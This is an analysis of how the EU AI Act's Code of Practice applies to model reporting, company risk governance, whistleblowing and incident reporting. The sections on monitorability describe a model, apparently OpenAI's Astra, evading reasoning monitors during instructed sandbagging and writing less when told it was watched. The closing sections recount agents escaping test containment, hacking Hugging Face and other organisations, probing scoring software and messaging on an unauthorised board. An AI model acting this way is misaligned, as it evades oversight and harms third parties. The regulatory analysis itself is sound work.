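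According to the card, the outside evaluator Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage, and could see the model's written reasoning on only two of them. Apollo found little misbehaviour, but concluded that this was not substantial evidence either way because time was short and the model often recognised that it was being tested. If OpenAI relied on this evaluation in a Model Report, it should explain why three days were enough, given the Code's usual 20 business days, or how it accounted for the shorter testing period.

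Such a document can quickly become outdated. Within four weeks, OpenAI had corrected Astra's health scores in the card after finding a misconfigured test, and had added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The Code would require a company to consider, before launching such a product, whether constant, independent operation undermines the company's justification for releasing the model.

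### When a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor

When OpenAI released Astra, it disclosed that the model's "monitorability" had decreased compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor reading Astra's written reasoning is less likely to detect misbehaviour. This kind of change belongs in a Model Report under Measure 7.5, which gives the example of a chain of thought that is "less legible by humans".

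Reduced monitorability clearly counts as information relevant to assessing how well safeguards work, the broader category that the Code's example illustrates. The example itself doesn't match Astra's case exactly, because AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning, although the model wrote in a compressed style. The larger problem is what Astra leaves out.

OpenAI tested how well its models control their written reasoning by giving them instructions such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. In reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. Astra also relies less on written reasoning. On maths problems answered without any, AISI measured a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, although it warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

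The effect was greatest when OpenAI instructed the models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught Astra in fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance. This limitation affects the whole Model Report, because a company uses the same kind of test to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

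Some evidence is reassuring. Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade detection, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every successful attack. But seeing actions is less useful for detecting underperformance, because a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake.

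Just telling Astra that its reasoning was being monitored also made it write less, and some of its successful attacks contained no written reasoning. OpenAI had ordered the attacks but not the concealment, so this result is harder to dismiss as obedience.

A good Model Report would identify every test and safeguard that depends on reading the model's reasoning, and explain what the company will use instead. It would also specify how far monitoring could deteriorate before the justification failed, for example by setting a minimum detection rate that the AI Office could check. OpenAI says it won't accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it gives no figure.

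The AI Office could also compare reports from several developers. OpenAI hasn't established why Astra gained so much control over its reasoning, but it found that the control increased during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. If other companies report the same pattern, the cause may be methods they share. A company can't withhold this information for three weeks, because it also has to appear in an interim report.

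### Records for ten years

Under Commitment 10, the company must keep more detailed records than the Model Report contains and provide them if the AI Office asks. These include detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations and, as far as the company knows, of how the model fits into AI systems. The company must keep the records up to date and retain them for at least ten years after the model's release.

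The company must also record its key risk decisions and why it chose particular methods to comply with the Code. It can keep these records in different places and compile them on request, but emails and chat messages are easily lost. The Code doesn't clearly apply the ten-year period to them. A cautious company would keep them for ten years anyway, since an investigator in 2033 may need to know why the company accepted a risk as well as what its tests showed.

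### Whether the public gets a summary

The duty to publish is much narrower than the duty to report. Under Measure 10.2, a company must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A Model Report summary must describe the assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. The company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The company doesn't have to publish a Model Report summary for a similarly safe or safer model.

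The Code doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so in practice the company makes the first judgement. Astra's reduced monitorability is a good case for publication, because other companies build products on the model and need to know about the weakness to compensate for it. They may rely on summaries of the model's reasoning to supervise it, and in AISI's tests, up to 80% of those summaries were missing on long cyber tasks.

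It is hard to tell which signatories have published summaries, because the European Commission's page about the Code lists the signatories but doesn't link to any summaries, and a company may publish one on its own website under another title. A system card could satisfy the duty if it covers the required points. OpenAI's card describes test results and safeguards, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that the card serves as a summary, at least for the risks it covers.

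### The dispute over secrecy

Some of the material in a Model Report is dangerous to publish. OpenAI, for example, withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, because users might not yet have installed a fix. It also kept its detailed biological attack scenarios private, but showed them to selected outside experts.

Confidentiality may also make developers more willing to describe the weak points of their filters, or their plans for the next model, because competitors and attackers won't read them. According to the Code's recitals, the AI Office will treat the information under Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule. The AI Office must protect it well, because the Code allows redactions in Model Reports only where national security law requires them, and a collection of unredacted reports from every major developer would be a very attractive target for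 spies.

The case for publication is that officials can make mistakes, and outsiders can't correct an argument they haven't seen. OpenAI found that the grading software for one hacking benchmark couldn't reliably identify the cause of a flaw, and it reported an improvement to the maintainer. It could do this only because the software was public. If the same fault were in a company's private test, the AI Office might be the only outsider with a chance of finding it.

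An accurate summary can also leave out what readers most need. OpenAI discloses in its short safety overview that monitoring Astra has become harder, but gives the figures only in the much longer system card. Someone who reads only the overview would not know that detection of hidden underperformance fell from nearly 100% to below 11%.

Companies may already remove sensitive details from what they publish, so the Code's "if necessary" condition isn't needed to protect secrets. If companies had to publish a summary for every new flagship model, they could still withhold exploits, filter weaknesses and security arrangements. They would have to disclose their main test results, safety margins and reasons for release, which are rarely much help to an attacker. This would create some extra work, and companies might write the summaries mainly to reassure. Random samples and full outside reports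 would still go only to the AI Office, so the public would depend on officials to check whether a reassuring summary was fair.

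## Assigning responsibility inside the company

Commitment 8 requires a company to assign clear responsibilities for systemic risk, give the people who hold them enough resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. It does so because the Model Report explains the company's decisions but can't ensure that anyone inside the company was free to question them. The company must also describe in its Framework how it has assigned these responsibilities.

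### Four responsibilities

Measure 8.1 distinguishes four responsibilities:

- Oversight: supervising how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk.
- Ownership: managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents.
- Support and monitoring: helping the owners manage the risks and checking how well they do it.
- Assurance: telling the supervisory body whether the company's processes and safeguards are adequate.

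The company divides responsibility for systemic risk among its supervisory body, its executives, its operational teams and, if it has them, internal and external auditors. Depending on national law, the supervisors and executives may sit on one board or two.

The roles in Measure 8.1 are nearly the same as those in the "three lines" model that banks and other large companies have long used, though the measure doesn't name it. In that model, managers who run the business are responsible for the risks it creates, specialists in risk and compliance monitor those risks, and internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board.

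The Code presumes that a company meets Measure 8.1 if it follows a more specific version of this arrangement. There, the executives who run research or product development are also responsible for managing the risks it creates. This makes sense because the head of research can change how the company trains a model, which a separate safety department usually can't do. But the executive who monitors the risks must not be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may create them.

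The earlier hacking example shows why. Whether the model reached the cyber tier depended on how the company combined its allowances for error. An executive who has promised customers a June release has a strong reason to prefer the method that keeps the model below the tier, and might sincerely believe it is the better one.

### A large and a small developer

A developer with 3,000 staff could organise itself like this:

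- Board of directors
  - Risk committee of three non-executive directors: oversight
  - Head of Internal Audit, who reports to the risk committee: assurance
  - Chief executive
    - Head of Research: owns the risks from training and internal use
      - Managers for pre-training, later training and coding agents: own the risks in their areas
    - Head of Product: owns the risks from release and new features
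      - Managers for each product: own the risks in their areas
    - Chief Risk Officer, who can also go directly to the risk committee: support and monitoring
      - Evaluation team with its own computing budget

If the hacking score reaches the cyber tier once the safety margin is added, the Chief Risk Officer reports this. The Head of Product must then limit the advanced capability to vetted customers, and the Head of Research must train the model to refuse to attack real systems. The risk committee asks whether both safeguards are ready. Later, the Head of Internal Audit checks whether the evaluation team chose the margin before it saw the score.

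Measure 8.1 doesn't specify who makes the final decision to release a model. In this company it could be the chief executive, but the Framework should identify the decision-maker and explain what happens if the Chief Risk Officer objects. For example, an objection could send the decision to the risk committee.

For example, an independent company with 120 staff and €30 million in turnover qualifies as an SME. One non-executive director can oversee systemic risk instead of a committee. The chief technology officer runs research and product development, so she owns the risks, and the chief operating officer monitors them. The company doesn't need an internal audit department if its supervisory body periodically assesses the work, for instance by approving the Framework assessment.

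For small firms, the Code requires at least one executive to monitor the risks but doesn't repeat the ban on that person also running research or product development. The chief technology officer could arguably take on the monitoring role, but the company should avoid this if it has anyone else suitable. If the only directors are the founders who run the company, nobody else is there to oversee them, so the company should appoint an outside director.

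### How a sound arrangement can fail

Conflicting roles can arise by accident. Suppose the large developer's Chief Risk Officer resigns in April, and the Head of Research takes over her duties until the company finds a successor. If the search lasts until July, the same person trains the model, decides how thoroughly to test it and tells the board that the June release is safe. Naming a deputy from outside research and product development would prevent this. A Chief Risk Officer with no second job could still have a conflict if her bonus depends on the Head of Product. That arrangement may satisfy the rule on separate roles, but it also gives her an incentive to approve the release.

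A risk committee can be powerless if it receives too little information. If executives show it one slide with a score of 38% and a tier of 50%, the model appears to be safe by 12 points. The committee would have no reason to ask about a margin it had never heard of. Measure 8.2 lists access to information and knowledge among the resources a company must provide, along with staff, money and computing power. The Chief Risk Officer should therefore write to the committee directly, and the committee should sometimes meet her and the auditor without other executives.

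A shortage of computing power can make a dangerous model look harmless. The model in the earlier example finds a working exploit in 10% of attempts, so the evaluation team has a 65% chance of seeing at least one in ten attempts. If a training run takes four-fifths of the team's chips, the team can make only two attempts, and the chance falls to 19%. Demand for chips may well be highest just before a release, so the company should reserve some for testing months in advance. The management body has to oversee this allocation, so it needs to know how much computing power the team asked for and how much it got.

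The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged OpenAI to rebuild "lost safety team capacity".

### Risk culture and how to check it

Measure 8.3 requires the company to promote a healthy risk culture, so that the people responsible for systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. Samwald and colleagues give seven indicators of such a culture. These are examples, so a company doesn't breach the Code just because one is missing.

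| Indicator | Possible evidence | Can the public check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the Framework to staff | Briefings and internal messages | Rarely |
| Staff can challenge risk decisions | Minutes that record objections and the replies | Rarely |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Bonus rules and reporting lines | Only if the company publishes them |
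| Anonymous surveys find that staff understand the Framework and feel able to raise concerns | Questions, response rates and results | Only if the company publishes them |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | Number of reports and what followed | Only if the company publishes them |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | The policy and the yearly notice | The policy, if it is online |
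| The company doesn't retaliate against people who inform the authorities | Dismissals, lawsuits and exit agreements | Partly, because the reasons are often in dispute |

The AI Office can check more than the public can, because Article 91 lets the Commission request any information it needs to assess compliance. The Office should treat reassuring figures with care. If 95% of respondents feel comfortable raising concerns but only 40 of 200 safety staff replied, those who feel uncomfortable may be among the 160 who did not. An internal channel that receives no reports is also ambiguous, since staff may have nothing to report or may not trust the channel.

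### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Article 87 of the Act applies Directive (EU) 2019/1937, the EU's whistleblower law, to people who report infringements of the Act. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows that the Omnibus left this article unchanged. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) states that such reports have come within the Directive's scope since 2 August 2026. Before then, people who reported a breach had to rely mainly on confidentiality, unless the report also concerned an area that EU law already covered, such as product safety or privacy.

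Koivula and Koch explain in a guide to the Directive that it protects employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and others who learn of a breach through their work. Whistleblowers don't have to prove the breach, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe the information was true. If the company later dismisses or demotes a whistleblower, it must show that the decision had nothing to do with the report.

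Companies with at least 50 employees must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers can also go straight to the authorities. The Directive protects people who go to the press under narrower conditions, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

The Directive's geographical limits matter because several of the largest developers are American. It protects an engineer who works in Dublin, even on an American contract, but not a colleague who works in San Francisco on a Californian one. Koivula and Koch also think it is unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model.

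Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal acts, so they may not protect someone who reports a danger that isn't illegal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in a 2024 open letter (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Article 55 narrows this gap, because failing to assess or mitigate a systemic risk is now a breach that staff can report. But an engineer who believes her company has followed every rule and its model is still too dangerous may have no breach to report.

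The Code's indicator on retaliation is broader. It covers anyone who gives the authorities information from their work about systemic risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. It doesn't require a breach of the law or a connection to the EU. The AI Office could therefore count the dismissal of the San Francisco engineer as a sign of a poor risk culture, although the indicator gives her no right to get her job back.

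American law may not fill this gap. *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers was still pending in November 2026. California has its own protections, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible.

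### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office launched an online tool for whistleblowers on 24 November 2025 (Mondaq, *EU AI Office launches whistleblower tool to report AI Act breaches*). Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models can use it. Users can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The general complaints tool would not be a substitute because it requires complainants to identify themselves and excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55 (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

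Suppose an employee reports on 7 June 2027 that her company has skipped its biological tests for a model due out on 28 June. Under Pingen's response times, the AI Office should confirm receipt within seven working days, by 16 June. It should tell her whether it is competent to handle the case within 14 working days, by 25 June, which is the last working day before the release. Feedback on what it has done may take until 7 September, or until December in exceptional cases. The AI Office can act sooner than these limits, but an employee who wants to prevent a release should report as early as she can.

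Even if the report is anonymous and the inbox is secure, the company may guess who sent it if only three people knew about the skipped tests. The employee may then need the Directive's protection against retaliation. Koivula and Koch expected that protection to be strongest for people who report to national authorities, but they wrote before the tool existed. They advise potential whistleblowers to consult a lawyer before reporting anything.

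### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares companies' governance, using public evidence and company survey responses up to 3 June 2026. Its panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. Three of the four indicators behind these grades concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns company structure. The grades don't measure compliance with the Code, so a B doesn't show that Anthropic meets Commitment 8.

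OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and the institute recommends removing that power. An override wouldn't automatically breach the Code, because Measure 8.1 doesn't give the people who monitor risk a veto. The company would still have to determine that the risk was acceptable. A well-run company would also tell its risk committee about any override before the release.

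The institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. It recommends an executive risk officer and an independent audit, which closely match the Code's monitoring and assurance roles. Google may have equivalent roles that it hasn't made public. As a signatory, it has to tell the AI Office in its Framework how it allocates responsibilities, even if it doesn't publish that information.

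Information about reporting channels used to be scarce. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* described OpenAI as the only major AI company that had published its policy, and named Anthropic and Google DeepMind among those that had not. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to publish its policy, as OpenAI had. The institute's main recommendations a year later don't repeat this request, but that doesn't prove that Anthropic has published a full policy.

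OpenAI's record shows why a published policy isn't enough. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. In January 2026, it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI retaliated, but in a case under the Directive, the company would have to prove that it didn't.

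## Monitoring released models and reporting serious incidents

Measure 3.5 requires the company to monitor each model from release until retirement, so that it finds out if a risk it accepted is no longer acceptable. Warnings from employees are not enough, because much of the harm from a released model happens on other people's computers, where employees cannot see it. Under Commitment 9, the company must also track, document and report serious incidents throughout the model's life, with resources that match the severity of the incident and the model's part in it.

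### How a company learns of harm

The Code lists eleven example monitoring methods, which a company must take into account, though it doesn't have to use all of them. Some rely on people reporting problems through feedback forms, anonymous channels or bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Others use the company's own records, such as logs of customers' questions and the model's answers, or the written reasoning that the company hides from users. The company can also search software repositories, collections of known malware, forums and social media. Outside researchers with access to the model may find problems too.

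Measure 9.1 adds police and media reports, research papers and incident databases to the sources the company must check for serious incidents. It must also tell users, and firms that build on its model, which channels they can use to report an incident to the company or directly to the authorities.

Firms that build on the model often see harm that the AI company can't. If a bank uses the model to answer customers' emails and the model starts sending account details to the wrong people, each reply may look like ordinary customer service in the AI company's logs, but the bank knows who should have received it. If the AI company offers its own chatbot or coding agent, it has to monitor the model there as well.

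Logs cover far more activity than complaints do, but their volume makes rare events hard to find. Suppose customers run 20 million sessions a day, of which 20 are seriously harmful. An automated monitor catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless ones. It would raise about 2,019 alarms a day, of which 19 would be real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take 21 people working full time.

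Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, similarly argues that detecting bad behaviour in a single run by monitoring a model's written reasoning is different from raising useful alerts across millions of runs. Küsters concludes that such monitoring offers little practical protection. That may go too far, since a company can rank its alerts and check the worst first. But if users can download the weights, the company has no logs of what they do and has to rely on public sources and people who come forward.

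In some recent cases, outsiders noticed the problem before the developer did. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected OpenAI's agents in its systems without knowing whose they were. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that independent security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI's agents also used a German-language wiki as a makeshift discussion forum. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that monitoring public forums for patterns of use, a method the Code already lists, could have caught this.

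Entries in incident databases often appear too late to warn the company whose model caused the harm. For example, the OECD incident monitor's entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI publicly identified its models as the cause. Such entries are more useful to other developers, who can check whether their own models could do the same.

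Monitoring under Measure 3.5 starts only at release, but Commitment 9 also covers development, so a company needs records of its internal tests too. It has to start keeping them before anything goes wrong because, according to the Code's recital on incident reporting, the relevant information is often scattered and may be gone by the time a company hears of an incident. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days and a victim comes forward after 45, the company may be unable to reconstruct what the model did.

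### When the first report is due

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within | Does Article 3(49) list this harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days | No |
| A person's death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

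The company counts the reporting deadline from the day it becomes aware of its model's involvement, which can be later than the incident. For example, if a company reads on Monday that hackers have broken into a hospital and discovers on Thursday that they used its model, it counts from Thursday. Indirect involvement is enough to trigger the duty to report. The company can't wait for proof, because the duty also applies if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm.

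A company could still delay its deadline by investigating slowly, and the Code doesn't specify whose knowledge starts the reporting period. If an engineer recognises the model's role in an incident on Thursday and tells her manager the following Tuesday, a cautious company would count from Thursday. It would also use the shortest deadline if an incident fits several rows of the table. The Code allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances.

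### One breach from first report to final report

In the earlier example, the AI company released its model on 28 June 2027. On Monday 6 September, a logistics firm in Hamburg tells the AI company that an agent has broken into the firm's servers and copied customers' addresses. The AI company checks its logs and confirms the same day that the agent ran on its model. The first report is due five days later, on 11 September, and the company files it on 10 September.

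Measure 9.2 lists nine items of information. The first report must cover items 1 to 7, to the best of the company's knowledge, and must state what the company doesn't know yet.

| Item | What the company might write on 10 September |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | 2 to 5 September, according to the server records |
| 2. Harm and victims | An agent copied the addresses of about 40,000 customers of the logistics firm |
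| 3. Chain of events | A user asked the agent to collect delivery prices, and the agent went beyond the public website |
| 4. Model involved | The model's name and version |
| 5. Available material on the model's involvement | Session logs, and server records from the logistics firm |
| 6. The company's response | It suspended the user's account and switched off one of the agent's tools |
| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | Warn other firms that use the same server software |
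| 8. Root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs and any safeguards that failed | Still under investigation |
| 9. Connected patterns from monitoring, such as near misses | Still under investigation |

The last item can change how serious the case looks. If the company later finds that agents also tried and failed to break into eleven other firms in August, the Hamburg breach was not an isolated accident.

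While an incident is unresolved, the company must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks, with updates and any missing items that have become available. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Suspending one account wouldn't resolve the Hamburg incident, because another user's agent could do the same thing. If the company has retrained the model and tested a new safeguard by 20 October, it must then send a final report covering all nine items within 60 days.

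| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6 September 2027 | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| 10 September | It files the first report, a day before the deadline |
| 8 October | Last day for the next report, four weeks after the first |
| 20 October | The company resolves the incident |
| 19 December | Last day for the final report |

If a company files a report early, its next update is due earlier by the same amount of time. If similar incidents occur in the meantime, the company may include them in the same reports, as long as it meets the deadlines for the first incident.

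The company must keep the documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. It must therefore keep a final report dated December 2027 until at least December 2032, and it makes sense to keep the rest of the file with it.

Two of the dates in the calendar fall on a weekend, Saturday 11 September 2027 and Sunday 19 December. Weekends count towards these deadlines, because Measure 9.3 uses "days" where other parts of the Code use "business days". But under Regulation 1182/71, the EU's general rules on time limits, a period ending on a weekend or public holiday runs until the end of the next working day. On that basis, the first report would be due on Monday 13 September and the final one on Monday 20 December.

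The regulation also requires any period of two days or more to include at least two working days. A company that learned on a Friday that its model had permanently damaged a power station would therefore have until Tuesday instead of Sunday. However, the regulation governs the EU's legal acts and the Code is voluntary, so it is uncertain whether a signatory can rely on the extra days. Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" in any case, so the company should plan to report on the Saturday.

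### Which incidents are serious enough

The Code's deadlines don't exactly match the legal definition. Article 3(49), as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, covers an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of the listed harms. This definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and it refers to systems, although Article 55 is about models.

The reference to systems rarely matters in practice, because a model can't do anything until software runs it, and a chatbot or an agent is normally an AI system. It could matter if someone steals a model's weights, because copying a file from the company's server is hard to describe as an incident or malfunction of an AI system.

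The missing category matters more. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails over any competing interpretation of a term in the Code. On a strict reading, a signatory therefore has to report a cybersecurity breach as a serious incident only if it also leads to one of the harms in the Act, and the five-day deadline then applies. The Hamburg breach probably qualifies, because copying people's addresses can violate EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. A break-in at a server that holds only public test data might not qualify, however sophisticated, and a theft of weights might not qualify until somebody used them to cause harm.

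The strict reading is probably right as law, because the glossary states which definition takes precedence and a voluntary code can't extend a legal duty. The argument for a broader reading is that signatories have agreed to a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks", which would have little effect if most such breaches fell outside the definition. The Code's aim of mitigating systemic risk also favours the broader reading.

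A company would still be unwise to stay silent about stolen weights on this ground. The AI Office can't help contain a theft it doesn't know about, and reporting one is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code's recitals state this, and the Commission has made it clear too, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The Commission has published little that would help a company decide borderline cases. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes a form, dated 4 November 2025, for providers of systemic-risk models. Its fields follow Commitment 9, but it helps a company only once it has decided to report. The European Commission (2025) also drafted guidance on serious incidents, with definitions and examples, but it covers only high-risk AI systems under Article 73 and expressly excludes the duty in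 Article 55. A model provider can therefore consult its examples but not rely on them. DLA Piper notes that industry had already criticised the vague terms in Article 3(49).

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025, so there are few examples from other governments to follow.

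The RubyGems and wiki cases show how much the reporting threshold matters. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* reports that RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days in May 2026 and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry only for harmless tasks and to gather public information, and that it couldn't confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. The four-day suspension was disruptive but not irreversible, so the strongest ground for reporting would be serious harm to property.

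A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, describes this as a failure to file a report the Act required. That goes further than Euractiv's article, which notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

Hennis writes that OpenAI filed a serious incident report about the wiki case, but Euractiv reports that it did not. Euractiv is probably right, because its article is more recent and covers the wiki, RubyGems and Hugging Face cases separately. Hennis is more convincing on the law, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and agents' messages on a dormant wiki could hardly be called serious harm to property. Euractiv infers from these cases that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty quite narrowly.

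Signatories don't have to report near misses separately. The AI Office can still learn of a near miss from item 9 of a later incident report, or if the near miss leads the company to update its Framework or Model Report. In the Hamburg example, the AI Office might never have learned of the eleven failed break-ins if the twelfth had failed too.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents in 2026

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*), but didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, according to its technical report, and went public the next day.

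METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked. The supposedly isolated agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, so OpenAI's monitoring had failed as well as its containment. According to the OECD's entry, nobody stole customer data.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a model for internal use) had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic traced the break-ins to tests it had configured incorrectly, some as early as April. A company that kept its test logs for only 30 days could not have investigated the earliest cases.

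Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed them privately before going public, according to The Indian Express, which means OpenAI told the Commission by 21 July. If OpenAI first became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, this was well within the Code's five-day deadline, although a private briefing isn't necessarily a report with all seven items. Euractiv confirms that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. For Anthropic, the officials mentioned only a briefing and further information to come.

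Hennis reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that a company has to be precise about the measures it will take. By that standard, a private briefing that left out the planned measures would not be enough.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a company places the model on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Read literally, these provisions give a developer two legal grounds for not reporting damage caused by an unreleased model.

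Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, defended this reading in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (14 October 2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises his argument that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from a test. He also called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. Küsters likewise thinks the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the reporting duty.

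The Commission takes a broader view. In September it told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of the large pre-training run until retirement. Article 55(1)(b) gives this view some support, because it covers risks from a model's development.

An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a more limited version in October. The official said "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

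The two statements are compatible if the duties exist during testing but the Commission enforces them only after an escape has affected the EU market. That would produce odd results. If the same kind of agent escaped twice, breaking first into a company with French customers and then into one that sells only in Canada, the Commission could enforce the Act over the first escape but not the second, although both revealed the same weakness. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) likewise concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

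Article 2(8)'s exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and this exception could help the Commission. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the provision applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. The exception seems meant for companies that deliberately test outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape fits it poorly. But if an escape doesn't count, the Act would cover a company that openly tests its agent on the internet and not one whose agent gets there through poor containment. That would reward carelessness, which is a good reason to prefer the Commission's result even if its legal basis is uncertain.

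Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He attributes the difficulty to the Act's design as product legislation, which relies on concepts such as placing on the market. He notes that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether an AI company should only have to show that it didn't want an escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. The second approach would be fairer to companies that invest in containment.

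Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission has already sent several developers formal requests for information covering whether models run in environments they can't break out of. By mid-October, the Commission hadn't announced any finding that OpenAI or Anthropic had broken the law.

### Were the two incidents reportable?

In the Hugging Face case, the testing exclusion is weaker than it first appears. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models powered the agents. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, is available in Europe. If it was already on the EU market when the agents escaped, OpenAI can't easily describe the test as pre-release. OpenAI might reply that it was testing a different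 version, but the Commission's guidelines count versions from the same large training run as one model. The argument for excluding the other model is stronger if it was unreleased.

The severity of the harm is less certain. The breach clearly fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, but under the Act it must also have caused one of the listed harms. Euronews reported that the breach affected customers in the EU. If it exposed their personal data, it could have breached obligations that protect fundamental rights, even if nobody took the data. The cost of repairing Hugging Face's systems could also amount to serious harm to property, although the Act gives no threshold. On balance, OpenAI was right to treat the breach as reportable. Because OpenAI reported it voluntarily or out of caution, nobody has had to decide whether the company was obliged to.

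Anthropic's case is harder to judge because it involves three organisations and three models. Whether the Act required a report could differ for each break-in, depending on whether the model was on the EU market at the time, whether the organisation had customers or systems in the EU, and what damage the model did. Anthropic's internal model is the most likely to fall under the testing exclusion. If that model broke into an organisation outside the EU and caused no lasting harm, the Act probably didn't require a report.

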